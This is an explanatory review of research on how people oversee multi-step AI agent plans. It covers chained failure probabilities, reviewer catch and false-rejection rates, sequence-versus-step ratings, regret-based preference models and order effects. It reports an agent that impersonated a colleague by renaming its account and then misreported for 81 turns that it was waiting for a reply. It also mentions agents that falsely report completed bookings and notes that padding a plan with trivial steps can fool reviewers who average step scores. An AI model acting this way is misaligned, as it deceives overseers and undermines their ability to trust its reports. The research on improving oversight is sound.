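# How people judge multi-step AI plans: whole sequences and single actions

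## What a reviewer of a multi-step plan has to judge

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, paying or editing files, to complete a task someone has given it. Most agents today connect a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to tools for acting on websites, files and databases. People who give an agent a task usually keep some control over it by approving a list of steps before it starts, allowing or refusing single actions as they come up, or reading the record when the work is over. In each case a person judges a sequence of actions, and can judge the whole sequence differently from its individual steps.

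Much of what researchers know about how people judge multi-step plans comes from psychology, auditing and robotics, where people judged sequences of events, evidence and movements. Experiments with AI plans are newer and fewer. Researchers need a clear account of what judging a plan well would be before they can use either kind of evidence to show that reviewers judge plans badly.

### Plans, actions and traces

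Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. In this sense, a plan is an ordered list of steps that an agent proposes before it acts. An action (or step) is one thing the agent does, small enough for a person to approve or refuse separately.

Agents rarely follow a plan exactly, though. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model reasons about the task, acts, receives an observation such as a screenshot or a tool's response, and picks its next action based on everything so far. The time-ordered record of that loop, called the trace, can contain steps that were not in the plan, and a reviewer who approved the plan has not approved those steps.

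People can step in before the plan runs, at each action, or after the task is done. Magentic-UI, a research interface for agents that work on the web, allows all three. Before the run, the user and the agent draft the plan together, and the user can edit it. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents this as early effort that lets people watch the agent less closely later. During the run, the user can join in the work and respond to errors. Afterwards, the user can verify the final answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of twelve people using the interface, participants could check that answer against a summary of the plan, a description of each action, and a screenshot for each description.

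The reviewer can see and change different things at each of these moments. Before the run, reordering the steps is easy, but the reviewer has to imagine what each step will do. When reviewing a single action, the reviewer sees the exact command but often little of what comes after it. Once the task is done, the reviewer can inspect the results, including any damage, but still needs to check the agent's own account. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes an agent's transcript from the outcome, which is the state in which the agent left its environment. For example, an agent can report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

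### Five reasonable steps that make a bad plan

Suppose an agent has the job of moving a small shop's customer records to a new system. It proposes to:

1. copy the customer records to the new system;
2. switch the website over to the new system;
3. delete the old records;
4. check that the copy is complete and correct;
5. email the owner to say that the move is over.

The plan is bad, even though the shop's owner could approve every step on its own. The copy and the website switch are necessary, deleting the old database avoids leaving customer data in it, checking is prudent and the email is polite. But if the copy went wrong, the agent finds out at step 4, after step 3 has destroyed the only records that could be used to redo it. Swapping steps 3 and 4 would let the owner recover from a bad copy, with the same five actions.

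Even with the swap, the website runs for a while on a copy that nobody has checked, and a few customers may find their details missing. But the owner can switch the site back to the old records, so the problem is only a nuisance.

*Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) sorts the mistakes agents make on tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it on the countertop. One of its categories, "Precondition Not Met", is close to this. It covers valid actions that the agent can execute only after finishing some other action. The shop's deletion is harder to notice because the delete command runs even when nobody has checked the copy of the records.

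Something similar happens in real runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to the way the steps connect and find no familiar model error in any single step. This slightly understates the fault in the individual steps, since an attentive reviewer might well have refused the renaming. The records plan is a clearer example, because a reviewer can examine each action closely and find nothing to refuse.

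### The arithmetic of chains

If a plan succeeds only when every step succeeds, and the steps succeed or fail independently, the plan's chance of success is the product of the steps' chances. For *n* steps that each succeed with probability *p*, that is *p*ⁿ. If each step has a 95% chance of success, a five-step plan has about a 77% chance and a twenty-step plan about a 36% chance.

Sinha and colleagues use the formula to work out how long a plan can get before its chance of success drops below some level *s*. The limit is roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the chance that each step succeeds. A plan's chance of success falls below 50% at 14 steps if each step is 95% reliable, and at 69 steps if each is 99% reliable. A modest gain in the reliability of single steps therefore allows much longer plans. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) gives the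 same relation as a rule of thumb, that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

Sinha and colleagues state that this formula assumes that every step has the same independent chance of success and that the agent never corrects itself, but neither assumption holds for real agents.

If a plan has twenty steps that each go right 95% of the time, multiplying the rates gives a 0.36 chance of success, but this assumes that the steps fail independently. If all twenty rest on one reading of the task, so that they go right or wrong together, the plan succeeds 95% of the time. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, the plan never succeeds, because the twenty 5% failure rates add up to 100%. The per-step rate alone does not determine where in this range a given plan falls. For five steps the range is much narrower, from 0.75 to 0.95. Multiplying is always valid if the rate used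 for each step is its chance of going right *given that the earlier steps went right*.

For language models, that conditional chance tends to fall as the run goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and had them keep a running sum, one word per turn, a task that needed no planning. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best had less than a 50% chance of a faultless run. The experimenters also planted errors in the history to separate two causes. A long history lowered accuracy even without mistakes, and mistakes lowered it further. Only the effect of length matters for the chance of a faultless run, because a run that already contains an error isn't faultless. Earlier mistakes make bad runs worse, though models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. The models date from 2025 and the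 task is artificial, so the direction of these effects is more likely to hold elsewhere than their size.

It is unclear whether the risk of failure rises or falls over a long task. Ord's half-life idea assumed a constant risk, and it fitted data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete. In February 2026 Ord withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk declines. Zhao (2026) then showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length cannot show whether the risk rises or falls. Suppose that each step has a 99% chance of success in half of all tasks and a 91% chance in the other half. The average is still 95%, but twenty-step plans succeed about 48% of the time, compared with 36% if every step had a 95% chance. The hard tasks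 tend to fail early, which leaves mostly easy ones, so the risk appears to fall although it is constant within every task. Zhao avoided this problem by using repeated runs of the same tasks, and found evidence against a constant or falling risk for five frontier models in METR's earlier data release. In the later release the answer depends on how METR's human task times were obtained, and both results rest on assumptions that the data cannot verify. Reviewers therefore have no general reason to check the later steps of a long plan less carefully.

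Agents can also recover from errors, which makes a long plan more likely to succeed than its error rate per step suggests. Duan and colleagues collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 traces of agents doing computer and web tasks, and in 725 cases the agent corrected the error without help. If agents recovered from about half their errors in every plan, a 5% chance of error per step would have the effect of a 2.5% chance, and the twenty-step plan would succeed about 60% of the time. This is a rough illustration because agents recovered from 55% of errors in one group of tasks and 33% in the other, and the two groups used different models and set-ups. Still, a reviewer who treats every wrong step as a failed plan will stop many runs that would have succeeded.

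*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action, such as deleting a record, submitting a form, sending a message or making a financial transaction, limits the corrections available for the rest of the run. In the shop, suppose that one copy in twenty is faulty and that the check catches nine faulty copies in ten. If the agent deletes before the check, as it planned, the shop loses records in 5% of moves, whatever the check finds. If it deletes after the check, the shop loses records only when the check misses a fault, in 0.5% of moves. The product rule gives the same figure for both plans because multiplication does not depend on order.

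A run can also become unrecoverable without deleting anything. *PIVOT* (2026) restarted failed travel-planning runs from successive steps, with no feedback, to find where they could no longer be saved. Of 20 runs where this test gave an answer, 14 became unrecoverable in the middle, four at the first step and two at the last. Restoring a saved backup of the agent's own state doesn't always help either. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs and judged that going back to just before the fault would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

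### Why the average step is the wrong standard

One problem with scoring a plan by averaging the scores of its steps is that the average ignores their order. In the records plan, the good and bad orders contain the same steps and so have the same average, but the bad order is ten times as likely to lose the shop's records.

Averaging the steps' chances of success can also hide a weak step. Suppose a plan has four steps with a 0.95 chance of success and one with a 0.5 chance. The mean is 0.86, but if the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is only 0.41. Adding five nearly harmless steps at 0.99, such as opening a settings page, raises the mean to 0.925 but lowers the chance that the whole plan succeeds to 0.39. An agent could therefore make a plan look better to a reviewer who averages by adding many trivial steps.

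Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe a related problem in safety research. A reviewer can combine individually correct results into a badly wrong overall assessment by misjudging how far the results share the same uncertainties. The paper is about bodies of evidence, so it applies to action plans only by analogy, but the mistake has the same form, in that the reviewer checks each piece and assumes the connections are sound.

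A reviewer can misjudge a plan only if there is a fact, independent of the reviewer, about whether the plan is good. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* research agenda assumes that there is. It treats a model's outputs, including its actions, as having "in-theory knowable ground truth quality" even when nobody can see that quality immediately. Wang and colleagues offer a usable way to spell this out. They specify a task by its goal, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent has authority to take, and a budget. For the shop, the goal is a website running on the new records, and the condition is that a complete set of records always exists somewhere. The agent may read and change the records and email the owner, but may not write to customers. A plan is faulty if following it would break one of these requirements or create a serious, avoidable risk of breaking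 one.

Risk matters even when a plan succeeds. The agent's original plan works in 95% of moves, but it is faulty every time, because the owner could have had the safer order without giving anything up. A reviewer who approves it has misjudged it, even if the copy happens to be good. A sound plan can also end badly through bad luck. Differences of taste are not misjudgements, so an owner who would like the email first is expressing a preference.

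In experiments, the "fact" is a label that somebody attached to the plan, and that label can be wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used only datasets with at least 90% label accuracy. That is a reasonable bar, but a few of the reviewers' apparent mistakes could still be the labeller's.

### Catching faults and rejecting sound plans

A reviewer can go wrong by approving a faulty plan or by rejecting a sound one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. The catch rate is the share of faulty plans that a reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound plans that the reviewer rejects. Discrimination is how well the reviewer tells faulty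 plans from sound ones, measured here as the catch rate minus the false rejection rate. Strictness is how readily the reviewer rejects any plan. All four terms also apply to single actions.

Five imaginary reviewers each judge the same 50 faulty and 50 sound plans. Because the two groups are equal in size, we can measure a reviewer's strictness by the share of all 100 plans they reject.

| Reviewer | Rejects, of 50 faulty | Rejects, of 50 sound | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination | Strictness |
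|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 50 | 50 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 100% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% |
| Careful and strict | 45 | 15 | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 60% |
| Careful and lenient | 35 | 5 | 70% | 10% | 60 points | 40% |

The reviewer who rejects everything catches every error without distinguishing sound plans from faulty ones, and would rank first in a study that reported only catch rates. The two careful reviewers are equally good at telling sound plans from faulty ones, but one catches 20 percentage points more of the faults. Which of them a shop owner should hire depends on how much worse a lost database would be than a delayed one.

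Strictness and discrimination are hard to separate in Shi and colleagues' results. Committees of three raters working without AI help caught 89.7% of the unsafe plans in one dataset of agent behaviour. They caught 81.2% when they saw an AI model's candidate answers with short reasons, and 84.9% when a model split the question into subtasks, most often with answers already filled in. Accuracy on safe plans was higher with both kinds of help. Raters who became less strict would produce this pattern even if they discriminated no better. Discrimination improved only if false rejections fell by more than the catch rate did, which was 8.5 points with the candidate answers and 4.8 points with the subtasks. The comparison is also observational, so differences other than the help may explain part of the gap.

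### Human error in supervision

The UK AI Security Institute, which researches the risks of advanced AI for the British government, treats systematic human error as a research problem in its own right. Developers train models on people's judgments of their outputs, so a model learns the errors that reviewers make regularly. In its research agenda, the institute lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among the sources of these errors, and assumes that the model knows more about the task than its judges do.

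Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that agents make the problem of human supervision more urgent because they act fast, in large numbers, and in ways that are hard to see into. They list five bottlenecks in that supervision, three of which bear directly on plans: limited attention and throughput, weak reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and difficulty verifying work beyond one's expertise. Funding for this research is modest compared with what companies spend on building agents. The fund described on the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, which began in 2025, and the Institute thought a similar round in 2026 unlikely.

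One concern in the agenda is that a person who audits an agent's work may find it hard to stay attentive because nearly all the actions are fine. Suppose that 10 plans in 1,000 are faulty and that the reviewer has a catch rate of 80% and a false rejection rate of 20%. The reviewer rejects 8 faulty plans and 198 sound ones, so about 96% of the rejections are mistaken. This reviewer judges about 800 plans correctly, while someone who approves every plan without reading it judges about 990 correctly.

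## Rating a whole sequence compared with rating its steps

A reviewer can score each step of an agent's work and then the work as a whole, and the two scores may differ. The most direct measurement of this difference comes from *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025). Participants rated a simulated AI that looked for people near railway tracks, first on single images and then on the whole sequence those images formed. The study applies to multi-step plans only by analogy, because finding a person in one image does not depend on success in the previous image, whereas the steps of a plan often depend on each other.

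### Ten images and one sequence

Experiment 1 had 33 lay participants, who each judged 48 sequences of ten still images from railway videos. Red ovals marked the people the AI had supposedly detected, but Müller had placed them by hand, without a real AI, to control which mistakes appeared. In a third of the sequences, every person had an oval. In another third, the simulated AI missed people who were hard to see because they were small, faint, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. In the rest, it missed people who were easy to see. Müller rotated similar scenes through the three conditions so that no condition had easier scenes.

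Participants first watched the ten images without ovals, at half a second each. They then rated the images one at a time from 0 to 100, with the original and the marked version side by side. Finally, the marked sequence replayed at one second per image, and they rated the whole sequence and explained their rating in writing.

Experiments 2 and 3 each had 33 new participants and used the same scenes. Experiment 2 replaced the obvious misses with false alarms, in which an oval covered an object such as a safety vest or a poster. Experiment 3 compared sequences with hard-to-see misses to sequences with both a hard-to-see miss and a false alarm.

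| Experiment | Fault in the sequence | Rating of the whole | Average of the ten images | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 95.0 | 95.4 | 0 |
| 1 | Hard-to-see miss | 66.2 | 74.5 | 8 |
| 1 | Obvious miss | 53.9 | 69.0 | 15 |
| 2 | None | 95.1 | 95.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Hard-to-see miss | 65.3 | 76.1 | 11 |
| 2 | False alarm | 78.8 | 84.3 | 5 |
| 3 | None | 95.8 | 96.1 | 0 |
| 3 | Hard-to-see miss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 7 |
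| 3 | Miss and false alarm | 65.1 | 73.5 | 8 |

When the AI made no mistakes, the whole sequence got the same score as the average of its images. Whenever it made a mistake, the whole sequence scored lower than that average. Müller had made no prediction about this comparison, but the result was the same in all three experiments, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

The rating of the whole also depended surprisingly little on how long a fault lasted. In Experiment 1, it averaged 68.9 when two images contained a miss and 55.5 when three did, then stayed at 56.1 for four to nine images and 57.8 for all ten. Experiments 2 and 3 showed the same drop after two images and no significant change beyond it. Adding a second kind of fault also had little effect. A false alarm alone lowered the rating by about 16 points in Experiment 2, compared with a flawless sequence, but adding one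 to a miss in Experiment 3 lowered it by only about 6.

### Why the whole scored lower

Müller's summary is that "a few bad apples can ruin an entire sequence". Suppose someone rates a clean image 95 and an image with a missed person 40. The average for a ten-image sequence would be 78.5 with three bad images and 40 with ten. Müller's participants rated the whole sequences about 56 and 58 respectively, so they were not averaging. Their ratings are closer to a rule that subtracts a roughly fixed penalty for any lapse of three or more images, and about two thirds of that penalty for a lapse of two. Müller noticed that many participants started from the top score and subtracted points for mistakes, without giving extra points for difficult detections. A single rating of the whole sequence preserves such a penalty, which an average would dilute with clean images.

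The sequences with three bad images showed different scenes from those with ten, so the level ratings may partly reflect the scenes. With only 48 sequences, Müller could not balance everything that might matter, such as how close the missed people were to the train.

The replay is another possible cause. Participants always rated the images first, then saw the marked images again, then rated the whole sequence. The second look might have shown them mistakes they had overlooked. If this were the main cause, the gap should be largest for people who were hard to see, because reviewers are less likely to overlook a mistake in plain sight. But the gap was almost twice as large for people in plain sight.

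The replay could still have affected the ratings by showing the images as one moving scene. People in Müller's scenes tended to look tiny at first and larger later, so an obvious miss often meant that the AI had missed somebody it had already found. Such a failure stands out more in a sequence than in a single image. Nobody in the experiments rated the whole sequence without the replay or before rating the images, so the replay's effect is unknown.

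Participants may also have answered a different question when they rated the whole sequence. For a single image, the AI's job is to find the people in it. For a sequence, participants might naturally ask whether the AI kept track of everyone, or whether the train would have hit somebody. In Experiment 1, about 13% of the written explanations mentioned when the AI detected a person, for example that it was too late, and a similar share mentioned that it lost people or wavered, neither of which a single image can show.

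Participants also judged danger, although the instructions said that the AI could not assess it and only had to detect people. The whole sequence scored 36.3 when the AI missed a hard-to-see person on the tracks right in front of the train, and 81.9 when the missed person was far away and clear of the tracks. This was the largest effect in the study. Müller concludes that participants may have rated the AI on the broader task of avoiding collisions instead of on detecting people. That would explain the gap between sequence and image ratings only if participants did this more often for whole sequences than for images, but Müller reports the effect of danger only for whole sequences.

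The better-supported explanations are that bad images count for more than good ones and that people answer a different question when they rate a whole sequence. Both can be true, because a person who asks whether the AI kept everybody safe will count one serious lapse for more than several good images.

### Whether the harsher rating is wrong

Müller had no correct score to compare either rating with, so the gap alone does not show which rating was mistaken. The average could be the better rating, because a train would decide whether to brake from several images, and good detections before and after a brief lapse could make up for it. If so, the whole-sequence raters overreacted. But good detections in other images do not help a person whom the AI misses at the critical moment, which is an argument for rating the whole sequence. The average has the same flaw in the shop's records plan, where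 four harmless steps do not undo a deletion that came too early.

The choice of method could change whether a system passes an audit. With a pass mark of 70, the AI with hard-to-see misses in Experiment 1 would pass on the average rating of its images (74.5) but fail on the rating of the whole sequence (66.2).

Whole-sequence ratings were harsher than image ratings, but they did not clearly separate faulty sequences from flawless ones any better. In Experiment 1, obvious misses lowered the whole-sequence rating by 41 points and the image average by 26. But whole-sequence ratings also varied more between participants, with a standard deviation of 15.5 against 8.9. As a rough comparison, dividing each drop by its standard deviation gives about 2.7 for the whole sequence and 3.0 for the images. For hard-to-see misses, the figures are 2.1 and 2.3, while in Experiment 2 the whole-sequence ratings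 separated misses slightly better.

In the journal version of the study, Müller proposes that developers might build the human habit of mixing judgments of detection with judgments of danger into AI systems, instead of treating it as a defect in the evaluators. That is reasonable for a system that drives a train, but less helpful to an auditor who has to check whether one component does its narrow job, because a low score could mean either a poor detector or a dangerous scene.

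### The chance that every step works

When there is no visible fault and the reviewer has to estimate the chance of success, the error tends to go the other way. *On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973) asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that they overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one of several events would happen, because they judged both to be closer to the chance of a single event than they really were.

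For example, suppose someone can bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which nine in ten are red, putting the marble back each time. The first bet wins 50% of the time and the second about 48%. The second looks better to anyone who lets the 90% chance of each draw influence the estimate for all seven. The reverse mistake is to underestimate the chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which one in ten is red. That chance is about 52%, but the 10% chance of each draw makes it look smaller.

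Overestimating the chance that several likely events will all happen makes a plan look safer than it is, because the plan works only if every step works. Underestimating the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen has the same effect, because the plan fails if any step fails. Suppose a plan has twenty independent steps, each 95% reliable. The product rule gives the plan a 36% chance of working. A reviewer who settles halfway between 95% and 36% would estimate about 65%, and so would expect roughly 35 failures in 100 runs when there would be about 64. For a five-step plan, the same reviewer would expect about 14 failures when there would be about 23.

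This error is close to scoring a plan by the average of its steps, because the average of twenty 95% chances is also 95%. It matters less when the steps tend to succeed or fail together, because the plan is then more likely to succeed than the product of the steps' chances would suggest.

The two findings are compatible, because Bar-Hillel's participants judged chances, while Müller's judged performance they could see. Together they suggest that a reviewer could overrate the shop's plan before the run, because every step looks likely to work. After the run, one visible mistake, such as an email to the wrong address, could lower the rating of the whole run by more than it lowers the average of the steps, so the reviewer may be too hard on the result. This is an inference from two separate experiments, since neither tested estimates and ratings on the same plan.

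### What breaking a sequence into parts does

Presenting the same sequence differently can also change its overall rating. Ariely and Zauberman (2000), in *On the Making of an Experience*, proposed that people remember a finished experience by one overall impression and combine several finished experiences by roughly averaging those impressions. If so, the overall pattern of a sequence, such as whether it improved or got worse, should matter less when the sequence is broken into parts.

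They illustrate this with a play whose enjoyment rises from 4 to 9 over six equal periods, or falls from 9 to 4. Suppose the audience scores any single stretch halfway between its average and its last value, and averages the scores of separate stretches.

| How the audience divides the play | Rising from 4 to 9 | Falling from 9 to 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece | 7.75 | 5.25 | 2.5 |
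| Three acts | 6.75 | 6.25 | 0.5 |
| Six separate scenes | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

In their first experiment, 54 students heard unpleasant sounds whose loudness rose, fell, or did one and then the other. Every pattern contained the same total amount of noise. Some sounds were continuous, and others were broken up by silent gaps. Students rated the annoyance of the whole sound from 0 to 100. Continuous sounds that were getting louder at the end scored 81.5 and those that were getting quieter scored 51.3, a difference of about 30 points. With gaps, the scores were 74.3 and 58.8, a difference of about 15. The gaps brought the scores closer together but did not make the sounds more or less annoying overall.

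Asking for ratings along the way had a similar effect. Half the students also moved a marker on a screen to show their annoyance from moment to moment. The difference between the two kinds of ending was about 28 points for students who rated only at the end, and 18 or 19 points for those who also rated throughout. A second experiment with 120 students replaced the noise with the rising and falling value of a simulated share portfolio, and both effects appeared again. In Ariely (1998), continuously reporting the intensity of pain also changed people's later ratings of the whole experience. In four further experiments in *Differential partitioning of extended experiences* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2003), dividing an experience into more parts weakened the effect of its overall trend and led people to weigh the parts more equally.

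These experiments tested how people felt about noise, pain or investment results, and nobody had to work out whether one part made another unsafe. Still, an interface that asks for a verdict on every action of an agent breaks the sequence up and collects judgements along the way, and both of these weakened the effect of the pattern in the experiments. If the same happens with plans, a reviewer who has just approved five reasonable steps may rate the plan close to the average of those approvals. That would be a bad way to judge the shop's plan, because its fault lies in the order of the steps.

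The same effect may have made Müller's gap smaller. Participants rated every image before they rated the whole, which could have pulled the rating of the whole up towards the average of the images. People who rated only the whole might have scored it even lower. Still, Müller's participants clearly did not just average their ten image ratings.

### Adding up rewards or adding up shortfalls

Developers often train AI systems by asking people which of two stretches of behaviour is better. To learn from the answers, they need an assumption about what people are comparing. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two such assumptions. Both start from a reward, a number for how good or bad each action's immediate result is.

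In the usual model, people add up the rewards within each stretch and tend to choose the one with the higher total. Engineers call this total the partial return. For two stretches A and B,

P(A over B) = logistic(sum of rewards in A − sum of rewards in B),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the totals are equal, the chance of choosing A is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows.

Knox and colleagues propose that people look at how far each action falls short of the best one available. Let V(s) be the total reward that the best possible behaviour could expect from situation s onwards. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect from taking action a in that situation and behaving as well as possible afterwards. The shortfall of an action is V(s) − Q(s, a), which is zero for a best action and positive for any other. The regret of a stretch is the sum of these shortfalls:

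regret(A) = Σ [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

P(A over B) = logistic(regret(B) − regret(A)).

A small example shows where the two models differ. A robot on a grid has to reach a goal and loses one point for every move. Two stretches both start four moves from the goal and last two moves. In stretch A, the robot moves towards the goal and ends two moves away. In stretch B, it moves directly away from the goal and ends six moves away.

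| | Moves left at the start | Moves left at the end | Sum of rewards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch A | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Stretch B | 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 |

Each move in stretch B has a shortfall of 2, because the robot wastes one move and needs another to undo it. The sum-of-rewards model gives a 50% chance that a person will choose A, since the totals are equal, while the regret model gives logistic(4), about 98%. Most people would surely choose A. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a pair of stretches with the same totals and a regret of 4 for the worse one.

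The sum of rewards can even be higher for the worse behaviour. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a brick wall and another that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The second car loses points for the scrape, but the first has not yet lost any for the crash, so the first has the higher sum.

Regret and the sum of rewards give the same prediction when two stretches start in the same situation, both run to the end of the task, and neither involves chance. The choice between them therefore matters most when a reviewer sees only part of a run or when luck affects the result.

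In the shop's plan, suppose that losing the records carries a penalty of 1,000 points, that the deletion has to happen at some stage, and that all other penalties are negligible. If the agent deletes the old records before checking the copy, it loses the records in 5% of moves, an expected penalty of 50. If it checks first, it loses them in 0.5% of moves, an expected penalty of 5. Deleting first therefore has a shortfall of 45, even in a run where the copy turned out to be good. In that run the two orders have equal sums of rewards, so the sum-of-rewards model predicts that people would see no difference between them, but a reviewer who compares regret would prefer checking first.

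Regret also differs from the average of the steps. A good step adds nothing to regret, so it cannot cancel a bad one, and an agent cannot lower its regret by adding trivial steps. Müller's participants similarly subtracted points from a perfect score. But their whole-sequence ratings stopped falling after three faulty images, whereas regret grows with every further bad action, so regret would not reproduce their ratings exactly.

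### Which model fits people's choices

Knox and colleagues compared the models on human choices. They recruited people online and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road surface and on any coins or roadblocks. Each person then saw 40 to 50 pairs of short drives and chose one from each pair. After removing people who had misunderstood the game or seemed inattentive, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

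Each model's loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the choices that people actually made. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. The sum-of-rewards model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they gave the actual choice a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 54% and 57%. The regret model fitted better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

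A more specific test also supported regret. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to choose the drive that had improved the van's position more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. The sum-of-rewards model cannot explain this because it does not account for where a drive starts and ends.

The researchers used the choices to train simulated drivers. With about 180 choices or more, both models produced nearly perfect driving. With 18 to 90 choices, the regret model did so more often than the sum-of-rewards model. Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data solely to help the sum-of-rewards model, which had produced driving worse than random moves without that data, so the comparison was not biased against that model.

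They also proved that what a developer can learn, even from unlimited choices, depends on which of the two models people follow. If every move in the grid game earned one point instead of losing one, the best behaviour would be to avoid the goal forever and keep collecting points. Under the sum-of-rewards model, people comparing drives of equal length would still make the same choices, because both totals change by the same amount. A developer therefore could not work out from those choices which of the two games people have in mind. The developer could do so if the choices followed regret, because the change alters which moves fall short of the best ones.

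*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* starts from the view that regret describes people's choices better than total reward does, and examines what happens when a developer reads those choices as totals of reward. The problem is relevant to chatbots because Knox and colleagues note that the best-known language-model applications compare sequences only one action long. If people choose by regret, the number a developer learns for each action is the negative of how far it falls short of the best available action. The developer then treats that number as the value of the action's result, although it depends on what else the system could have done. For example, deleting unchecked records gets a bad score partly because the agent could have checked them first, so the same score might be misleading where no check is possible.

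The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best action, or at least a better one. There is some evidence that they can for everyday physical tasks. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) found that people's judgements about others' goals and actions in tasks such as building with blocks closely matched a computer model that treats low-effort plans as more likely. But the participants were judging what somebody was doing, not how well they did it. Most people also have far more experience of moving blocks than of moving a customer database, and Knox and colleagues expect the assumption to hold less well when the person judging has less expertise.

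Their data also don't show how luck affects ratings, because nothing in the delivery game happened by chance. They suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or its outcome, and that training or interface design can push people towards one or the other. We therefore don't yet know whether reviewers would mark down the shop's agent for deleting unchecked records if the copy turned out to be good.

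## How the order of steps changes a judgement

Swapping steps 3 and 4 of the shop's plan turns a bad plan into a good one, so a reviewer should judge the two orders differently. But order can also change a reviewer's judgement when it makes no difference to the work. Suppose an agent updates a price list, orders packaging and answers a customer's email, and handles one of the three badly. None of these jobs affects the others, so a reviewer's opinion of the run should not depend on which one came last. If it does, psychologists call this an order effect. It is a recency effect if later items weigh more in the judgement, and a primacy effect if earlier items do.

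Most experiments on order effects asked people to judge court cases, patients, aircraft, their own discomfort or the work of a robot arm, so they apply to AI plans only by analogy.

### Revising a belief after each item

The best-known account is the belief-adjustment model, which Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) set out in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*. It treats a belief, such as the belief that a plan is safe, as a number between 0 and 1. Each new item of evidence has a strength between −1 (strongly against) and +1 (strongly for). After each item, the person revises the belief:

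new belief = old belief + weight × strength of the item

The weight depends on what the person already believes:

weight = α × old belief, if the item is bad

weight = β × (1 − old belief), if the item is good.

The numbers α and β, each between 0 and 1, represent the person's sensitivity to bad and good evidence. When someone is nearly sure that a plan is safe, their confidence can fall much further than it can rise, so bad evidence changes it a lot and good evidence hardly changes it.

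For example, a reviewer might start at 0.5 with full sensitivity (α = β = 1) and see one item that supports the plan (strength +0.5) and another that counts against it (strength −0.5).

| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Bad, then good | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The bad item halves the reviewer's current belief. It lowers the belief by 0.375 if the good item has already raised it to 0.75, but by only 0.25 if it is still at 0.5. The good item closes half of the distance to 1, so it also has a larger effect when it comes second. The final belief is therefore 0.25 higher when the good item comes last, which is a recency effect.

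The size of the effect follows from the formula. With full sensitivity, a starting belief S, a good item of strength *a* and a bad item of strength −*b*, the two orders end at

good then bad: [S + (1 − S)*a*] × (1 − *b*)

bad then good: S(1 − *b*) + [1 − S(1 − *b*)] × *a*.

The second exceeds the first by exactly *a* × *b*, whatever the reviewer's starting judgement. With lower sensitivity the difference is αβ*ab*, so halving both α and β in the example shrinks the effect from 0.25 to about 0.06. Stronger evidence therefore produces larger order effects, but only when the evidence conflicts. Two good items produce no order effect, because each closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1 and the result is the same in either order. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, likewise summarise the model as predicting strong recency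 for mixed information and no order effect when the information is all good or all bad.

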